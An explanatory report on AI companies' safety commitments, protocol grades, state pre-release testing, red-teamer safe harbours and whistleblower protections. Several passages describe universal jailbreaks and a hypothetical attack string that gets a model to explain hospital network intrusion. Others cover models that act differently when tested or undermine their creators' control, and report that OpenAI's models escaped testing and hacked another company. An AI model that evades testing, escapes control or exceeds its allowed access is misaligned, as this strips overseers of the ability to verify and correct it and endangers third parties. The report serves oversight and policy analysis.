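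The two readings can differ a lot. The real relationship is uncertain, but if the speed of progress were proportional to √(*W* × *C*), where *W* is research work and *C* is computing power, doubling research work with the same computing power would make progress √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. That would meet a threshold of doubled researcher productivity but not Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress, which would require four times as much research work. Anthropic's threshold is also hard to measure, because a company can't easily tell that a year will contain two years' worth of progress until much of the year has passed.

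Anthropic says the clarification did not significantly change the policy. In May 2026 it also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely fit the danger it had in mind. Revisions like these may be improvements, but they make it harder to hold a company to what it originally promised.

### Scores for the White House promises

Wang and colleagues scored how well companies had kept the White House commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators whose wording came from the commitments. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement is not very high, since two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments, and it is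 hard to say what counts as "advancing privacy". Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

Results varied widely between the indicators behind the 53% average. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. No company had enough public evidence of helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly.

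The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the individual scores only fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. The second-lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and half the companies scored zero on this.

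Only the sixth commitment included a promise to publish reports, so secrecy may explain some low security scores. But public documents showed that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably have disclosed something without making theft easier.

The date of signing explains little of the gap between early and late signatories. Inflection signed on the same day in July 2023 as six other companies, but it scored 36.7%, below the September group's average, while the other six averaged 74.4%. Those six are also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments, and they include some of the largest technology companies in the world. Money, staff and the association's guidance are all plausible explanations for their higher scores.

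### Grades for the protocols

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, grades companies on a wider range of practices twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June from public documents and survey answers. Each expert gave each area a letter grade and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

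| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated protocols, but the experts complain that these sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

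The experts also found that Z.ai, which had signed the Seoul commitments under its old name, still had not published the promised framework more than a year after the deadline. They told Mistral, another signatory, to publish "a full safety framework", so Mistral had delivered an incomplete one at best. The index does not grade Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Samsung or several other signatories, so it can't show how many companies met the deadline.

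There are reasons to be careful with the index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Two of the 37 indicators concern the institute's own projects. Companies do better if they answer its survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, and if they endorse a statement on superintelligence that it organised in October 2025. However, these two indicators cannot explain why some companies got a C and others an F.

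Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights. Its customers decide how to deploy the models and can add the safety controls they need. The objection is fair for safeguards that a company applies while it runs a model for users, but it does not excuse the lack of a full protocol. Mistral can still test a model before releasing the weights and decide in advance which results would stop the release. This decision is arguably more important for Mistral than for its rivals, because it cannot take the weights back.

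### The parliamentarians' letter to Google

On 29 August 2025, a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The activist group PauseAI published their open letter. They called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

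Google had made the model available to anyone for free on 25 March without publishing safety results. On 3 April its head of product for Gemini said that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would come later. A short card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific tests, which had found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The company mentioned outside testers but did not name them. Earlier that month, Google did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

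After the letter, Google DeepMind said that it was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models go through rigorous checks. It told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the British institute also received the model, but only after its public release.

The strength of the accusation depends on which promise Google supposedly broke. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. This is the weaker charge, because Google says it tested the model beforehand, and the promise did not require it to publish the results on the day of release. PauseAI has a stronger case on the promise to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessments. Google did not explain this in the model card or when reporters asked,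 and it gave a clear answer only five months after the release. Google could still reply that the commitment has no deadline.

The parliamentarians' requests would have closed these gaps. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable for every release, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each model and say when they did so.

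The British government could have settled the argument, because it had hosted the summit and its own institute knew when it received the model. In July, a member of parliament asked for the government's view of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework. She did not say whether Google had complied, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

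Other companies had similar gaps, but PauseAI's British director said the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London. xAI had released Grok 4 in July and still had not published a safety report for it when the letter appeared. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report for its Deep Research tool, and published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Companies decided for themselves when a release counted as a deployment and which models were at the frontier, so they could postpone or skip a report without admitting that they had broken a promise.

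### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic, the company with the best grades, made the most consequential change to a protocol. When it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it removed the commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

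Anthropic explained its reasons more fully in a post on the new version. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. But the results were often too unclear to persuade anybody, and the US government had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety. Some of the safeguards for future models might also be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing a model is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The company considered defining its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

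Anthropic has replaced the promise to pause with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of nonbinding goals on which it grades its own progress. It also publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report must discuss any gap between what the company does and what it thinks the whole industry should do. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report with little or no redaction, though this was not yet required for Anthropic's models when the policy took effect.

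In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the matter closely thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot. The experts behind the AI Safety Index told Anthropic to reverse the change. They found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. One of the experts, Stuart Russell, complained in comments published by the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

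Anthropic's argument from competition is stronger than its argument from unclear test results. Unclear results explain why its thresholds failed to persuade others, but they don't justify dropping the pause, because a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has more reason to be careful. Competition is not a new problem either, since Anthropic had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. But at that time it expected governments to be coordinating the most demanding safeguards by the time they became necessary, and it no longer does. California, New York and the European Union have started to require published frameworks, but nobody has required all developers to stop at the same point.

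Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised. It had always said it would revise the policy, and it made the change openly, before it reached the higher levels. But people had taken the promise seriously because it was supposed to bind the company when stopping became expensive, and it does little to bind a company that can rewrite it shortly before then. The Seoul commitments have the same weakness. Anthropic and the other signatories told governments they would not develop or deploy models whose risks exceeded their thresholds, but they can change the thresholds themselves.

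Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

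## 2023 to 2024: scientists ask for testing before release

A company that writes its own safety protocol also decides whether its model is safe enough to release. In October 2023, a month after the second group of companies signed the White House commitments, 24 scientists and scholars argued that governments should have a say in that decision. In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), they asked companies for if-then protocols only "to bridge the time until regulations are in place", and wanted independent scrutiny of those protocols in the meantime. The group included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, four scholars at Chinese universities, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped lead to today's AI. The journal *Science* published a revised version of the paper in 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks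 amid rapid progress*.

The paper proposed that regulators require developers to register their models, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Registration matters because regulators can't test models they don't know exist. Regulators would get access to advanced systems before deployment to test whether the systems could copy themselves, break into computer systems or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Governments would have to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to pause it. Small and predictable models would face few requirements.

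The paper also asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It called this comparable to spending on capabilities, although it could leave twice as much for everything else. The share would be hard to audit because some safety research also improves the product. For example, a company could get closer to a third by relabelling its existing work on making models follow instructions more reliably. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments specify a share.

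### Who has to prove what

The *Science* version puts the burden of proof on developers. They would have to show that a model is safe, and it could not go ahead just because evaluators had found no danger. A developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers already write safety cases for air traffic systems and for the infusion pumps that deliver drugs to hospital patients.

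The difference matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose they try 300 times to get Rook, the hypothetical model, to help with a pathogen, and it always refuses. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the testers can be fairly confident that the chance is lower than that. But if the chance were 0.1%, they would see 300 failures about 74% of the time, and someone who tried 3,000 times would probably succeed. Rook's maker, Corvid, can release it if evaluators have to prove that it is dangerous, but if Corvid has to prove that it is safe, the company needs more evidence, for example that Rook never learned the relevant biology.

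Scientists from China and Western countries asked for the same reversal at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The 19 signatories recommended mandatory registration of models above a capability threshold, tracking of AI incidents, independent audits, and the same one-third share for safety research. They also wanted developers to demonstrate "to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross certain red lines, both before deployment and, for the most advanced models, during training. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in both languages. The Chinese text is slightly stronger, because developers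 would have to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines to get the regulator's approval, which amounts to a licence.

One unusual Ditchley request was that developers give the authorities predictions of how their systems would behave in outside tests and after deployment. Even if a model did nothing dangerous, a wrong prediction would show that the developer had overestimated its understanding of the model.

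Strictly requiring developers to prove safety may amount to a ban. Bengio and colleagues wrote that if developers built advanced autonomous systems today, "we would not know how to make them safe", or how to test their safety properly. If so, no developer could honestly write a safety case for such a system. Russell accepted this consequence, saying that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

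At the third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, the signatories narrowed the demand. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) would require only limited testing for models below an "early-warning threshold". Above that threshold, the developer would have to submit a quantitative safety case that would convince the scientific community, and states could require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. This would spare most developers from making such a case, but the problem remains for the most capable models because it is unclear how anyone would calculate the chance that a model will deceive its makers.

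### What the tests should look for

A regulator also has to know which results are unacceptable. The second dialogue, in Beijing in March 2024, proposed five red lines. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories wanted to rule out any system that:

- can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it
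- unduly adds to its own power and influence
- substantially increases anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

A model that crosses the last line makes tests for the other four unreliable, so testers would ideally check it first.

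Some of these lines concern a system's abilities and others its behavior, which evaluators have to test differently. To measure an ability, they try to elicit the model's best performance, but to learn how it behaves, they have to observe it in situations it treats as real. Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" also leave some lines imprecise. The signatories knew this and asked for methods to make the lines testable before any model came close to them.

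They proposed to enforce the lines by giving a country's developers access to global markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met a common standard. At Ditchley, the signatories had also wanted developers to shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. A developer could not do this for a model whose weights it has already published.

By 2026 the scientists were more worried about cyberattacks. At the fifth dialogue, in London, they warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the hacking capabilities of states, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

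### Why signatures from both China and the West mattered

American developers often object to strict rules by arguing that Chinese rivals would not follow them. The dialogues couldn't bind those rivals, but they showed that senior Chinese scientists had similar worries and accepted similar remedies. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that talks between scientists can make the subject less political when governments are at odds. The Beijing signatories cited a precedent from the Cold War, when scientists and governments coordinated to help avert nuclear catastrophe.

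The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It argues that prominent Chinese figures helped make the subject a legitimate policy priority in China by attending the Bletchley summit and signing the extinction statement. The scientists who met in Beijing later presented their red lines to senior officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. That account comes from people with an interest in the meeting's success, and officials can express enthusiasm in private without committing to much.

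Chinese institutions' later actions are better evidence. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, and evaluated 18 models against them. These resemble concepts in the Beijing and Venice statements, and researchers from the laboratory had signed the Venice statement. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the framework as the first comprehensive one in China. That description isn't independent, because Concordia AI co-wrote the framework and its chief executive signed the statement from the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai in July 2025.

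By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had also signed voluntary commitments that cover safety testing, but Concordia AI found that the published accounts of how the companies carry them out were too generic to give much insight into individual companies.

No executive of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, though an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. The chief executive of Zhipu and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. But a chief executive's signature doesn't guarantee action. Zhipu's head agreed in March 2024 that developers should have to prove their models safe, and the company, now called Z.ai, later missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework by more than a year.

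### Bletchley and the testing institutes

The Ditchley signatories published their statement on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. World leaders also commissioned a regular scientific review. Bengio chairs the review, which has since produced the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

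The scientists had asked governments to require testing by law. Instead, developers voluntarily promised a new British institute access to their models, and most were reportedly slow to provide it. The United States also set up an institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary too.

The Ditchley statement came too late to have caused any of this, because governments need time to plan a summit or an institute. The scientists may have had some influence earlier and in person. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, was a research director in 2023 at the British government's Foundation Model Task Force, which became the institute.

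In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on risks such as weapons and cyberattacks and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* described the change mainly as an attempt to please President Trump, but also as a return to focusing on catastrophic risks. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told The Times that the voluntary testing agreements would become mandatory, but twenty months later they were still voluntary.

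### How a state institute tests a model

Suppose Corvid has such an agreement and gives the British institute access to Rook before release. The simplest form, "black-box" access, lets testers send Rook questions and read its answers, as a customer would. The *Science* paper called for outside auditors to have "white-box" access, which also lets them examine the model's internal workings. If Rook refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen, black-box testers see only the refusal. With white-box access, they are more likely to find out whether Rook lacks the knowledge or has merely learned not to share it.

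The testers then gave Rook tasks of increasing difficulty. The AI Security Institute's hacking tasks range from apprentice level to expert level, which can require up to ten years of experience. Models completed under 9% of the apprentice tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert task, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

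Testers have reason to test Rook both with its safeguards off, to learn what it could do for someone who stole its weights, and with them on, to learn how much work it takes to get around them. One measure of that work is the time testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting past a model's safety rules. The institute reported that this time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement. Its staff could still find some way around the safeguards of every system they tested.

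After testing, the institute tells Corvid what it found so that Corvid can fix the weaknesses before launch. It may also brief ministers and the security agencies, but the public learns less. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access, the minister replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). But Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records another minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had examined Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. The government evidently discloses its access when it wants to, so the public can't tell from its silence whether anybody tested a model.

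The AI Security Institute publishes some of its results. In a study of hacking abilities, it found that two Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute could test these two models without an agreement because anyone can download them, but it had no chance to have weaknesses fixed before the weights spread.

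The gap suggests how much time testing a closed model can give defenders. If testers find in January that a new closed model is dangerously good at hacking, its developer can add filters and monitor users. Between May and August, though, people would probably be able to download a model of similar ability and run it without those restrictions. Governments and companies would have until then to repair their networks. This estimate applies only to hacking, and the gap might widen again.

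### Where testing fails

Pre-release testers have only the time between receiving a model and its planned launch. Sometimes they have none, as when the British institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release. Better safeguards make short testing periods less useful, because testers need longer to find the remaining weaknesses. Suppose a tester needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one model and 40 times as long, or nearly seven hours, in the next. After another 40-fold improvement, the search would take about 267 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A lone tester given two weeks would probably report that the safeguards had held. Several testers could share the work, but the institute has only about 100 employees, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

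More time doesn't help if the model behaves differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2024 that advanced systems might do so. The calculation with 300 attempts assumed that Rook treats a tester like any other user. If Rook can distinguish a test from ordinary use, its 300 refusals are weak evidence of what it will do after release, and 3,000 would not be much better. By the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the signatories described this kind of problem as a present one, writing that some current systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". White-box access might reveal such behaviour, which is one reason to ask for it.

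Testing before release also cannot catch some dangers because they arise too early or too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped and hacked another company while they were still being tested. The Ditchley signatories had asked for proof of safety during training as well as before deployment, but the British agreements provide for access only before deployment. By then, a company may have been using a model internally for months. After release, a model meets other AI systems and users in combinations that no tester tried, so the Venice signatories called testing before release "not sufficient". They wanted developers to keep monitoring their models and to shut one down if it operated outside the conditions assumed in its safety case.

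Even a good test may change nothing, because neither the British institute nor its American counterpart can stop a release. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and the companies have kept releasing models. They may have fixed the worst gaps before release, which would be a benefit, but the companies themselves decided whether the fixes were good enough.

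In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked companies to listen to their scientists' warnings and told them that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). Under existing arrangements he could only appeal to companies, but he said that Britain would legislate "wherever necessary".

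### The American block on British testing

In September 2026 the British institute found that it also depended on the US government. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, its first model released without letting the institute test it beforehand. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The institute had, however, been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

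Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. If so, British testers could see a model before release only when the Americans finished their tests early enough. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

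The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Reuters repeated the report but got no immediate response from the White House or the two companies, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Narayan announced that Britain had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. He attributed this to several weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*).

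Narayan's announcement leaves some doubt about how much access the institute has regained. He named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while reports of the American request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so there is no official list of what the institute missed. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

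## 2024 to 2025: outside testers and company staff ask for protection

State institutes test AI models with the developer's consent, but most outsiders who look for flaws have no such agreement. They use ordinary accounts and try to make the models do things that the terms of service forbid. In March 2024, researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford published an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue such testers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith. More than 150 people had signed when the journalist Lucas Mearian reported on the letter. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that the total passed 350.

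### Why testers feared for their accounts

AI companies' usage policies forbid users from bypassing a model's safety rules or generating hate speech or abusive images. Breaking the policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the user's account or sue. Companies wrote these rules to deter criminals, but someone who wants to warn the public about a jailbreak has to type the same words a criminal would.

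The letter was based on *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 23-author paper in which Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't check these cases. In the one case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning.

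US law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue people who use its computers without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who get around technical locks on copyrighted works. Longpre and colleagues base their evidence for this risk mostly on older disputes over software security, though OpenAI argued in court that the New York Times had hacked its model while researching it for a lawsuit.

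For many researchers, losing the account is the more immediate worry, because their other work depends on it. Longpre and colleagues found that some researchers chose to study milder attacks or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without an account. These observations come from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone the terms had deterred completely, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common that is.

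### What the letter asked companies to promise

DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes the letter's two requests. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing flaws. The paper's model text also waives the terms of service for this research and commits the company to speak up for a researcher sued by someone else. A safe harbour cannot protect anyone from prosecution, which matters for people who test image generators, because producing some images is a crime.

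Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not suspend accounts for such research. Independent reviewers would decide who gets research access, and a researcher who lost an account could appeal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities could vouch for their own researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

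The promise about accounts is harder to keep than the promise about lawsuits. A court can decide months later whether a tester acted in good faith, but an automatic filter has to allow or block a request immediately. If it gives someone claiming to be a researcher instructions for growing a pathogen, a later appeal can't undo that. Checking researchers in advance avoids this problem but excludes the unknown outsiders the letter was meant to help.

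Another dispute was over who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Meta and Anthropic already protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision. A tester whose findings embarrass the company therefore depends on that same company to judge them fairly.

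### Which companies changed their terms

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. This is unusually direct evidence of the paper's influence, although the paper itself is the source and the change came before the letter had any public signatures. OpenAI's new wording left some doubt about which activities it covered. Cohere already allowed deliberate attacks on its models if testers disclosed what they found, but it made no explicit legal promise.

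By June 2024, several other companies had told Klyman and colleagues that they would not change their policies until a government compelled them. Most of these companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses. Competition can't easily explain the refusal, since promising not to sue researchers wouldn't put a company months behind its rivals. Klyman and colleagues blame cautious legal departments, but companies may also prefer that outsiders find fewer embarrassing flaws.

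Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) stated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. That brief draws on the original paper's review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what happened after that review. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Muir and colleagues, 2026) found that the terms of five leading providers still varied substantially in strictness in November 2025.

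In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs flaw-reporting programmes for other companies, published a standard text that companies could adopt. It includes the main legal promises from the 2024 proposal and "limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service". HackerOne's announcement does not name any AI developer that has adopted the text.

### How one flaw could reach every developer

Testers who are protected from lawsuits still need a way to report flaws to someone who can fix them. In 2025, many of the researchers behind the safe-harbour proposal published *In-House AI Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to send reports to every affected developer. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) presented a prototype of such a system, built after consulting 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI,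 Anthropic and Google.

They first compared 12 existing systems and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

Suppose a student finds that adding a string of odd characters to a prompt makes Rook, Corvid's model, explain how to break into a hospital's network. The same string works on two rival models. Without a shared reporting system, she has to find three channels and fill in three forms, or tell only Corvid and leave the other two models exposed.

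With FLARE-AI, she would fill in one form:

1. She answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last question stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence may be illegal.
2. She names the models and describes the flaw. Only six fields are compulsory, but developers also want to know the version and whether she used a website, a programming interface or another company's product.
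3. The system produces a report that other computers can read. She can download it without giving her name or leaving a copy on the server.
4. The system suggests recipients based on the models she named. She chooses among the three developers, security agencies and public incident databases, and it sends the report to all of them.
5. Each developer tries to reproduce the flaw and repair its model. She publishes after the agreed waiting period.

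Telling all three developers at the same time helps, because a fix that Corvid announces could show attackers what to try on the other two models. But each extra recipient also increases the risk that the details leak before any developer has fixed the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collections of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.

The system can't make a developer answer the student or fix the model, and it can't protect her from the companies she writes to. Her report shows that somebody broke the companies' terms of service, and each company may be able to find her account in its logs even if she leaves out her name. A shared reporting system therefore also needs the safe harbour. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers who reported real flaws, but have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

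### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

Outside testers can find flaws only in what a company lets them use, while its employees know about unreleased models, failed tests and ignored warnings. On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including four who still did and signed anonymously.

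They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law did not protect them well enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. If Corvid released Rook after unclear tests for biological weapons, it might be reckless, but in 2024 it would probably not have broken any law. An employee who told a regulator would have no crime to report and might still have broken a confidentiality agreement. (California passed a law to protect some of these employees in 2025.)

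The signatories therefore asked companies to commit to four principles.

The letter asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to retaliate for such criticism by taking away "any vested economic benefit". Quartz reported that OpenAI employees who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity in the company. For an early employee, that could be most of their wealth. OpenAI had already told former employees in May 2024 that it would not enforce its non-disparagement terms, so the letter did not cause that change. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote into its safety protocol that it would not use such terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

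Employees would be able to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation through a "verifiably anonymous" process. Employees would need to be able to check for themselves that the company couldn't identify them. This is difficult in a small team, where a detailed warning may reveal who wrote it.

**Open criticism.** Companies would let employees raise concerns with the same bodies and with the public, as long as the employees didn't reveal trade secrets. This exception could be broad, since a model's design may be both a trade secret and the source of the danger.

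**No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** Companies would not punish employees who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous channel, where one exists. They did not say who decides whether a channel is adequate, so an employee who misjudges this could be fired.

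Two months before the letter, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext for firing him over a security warning he had taken to the board.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

A similar dispute followed in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI development that September. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak had written that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did.

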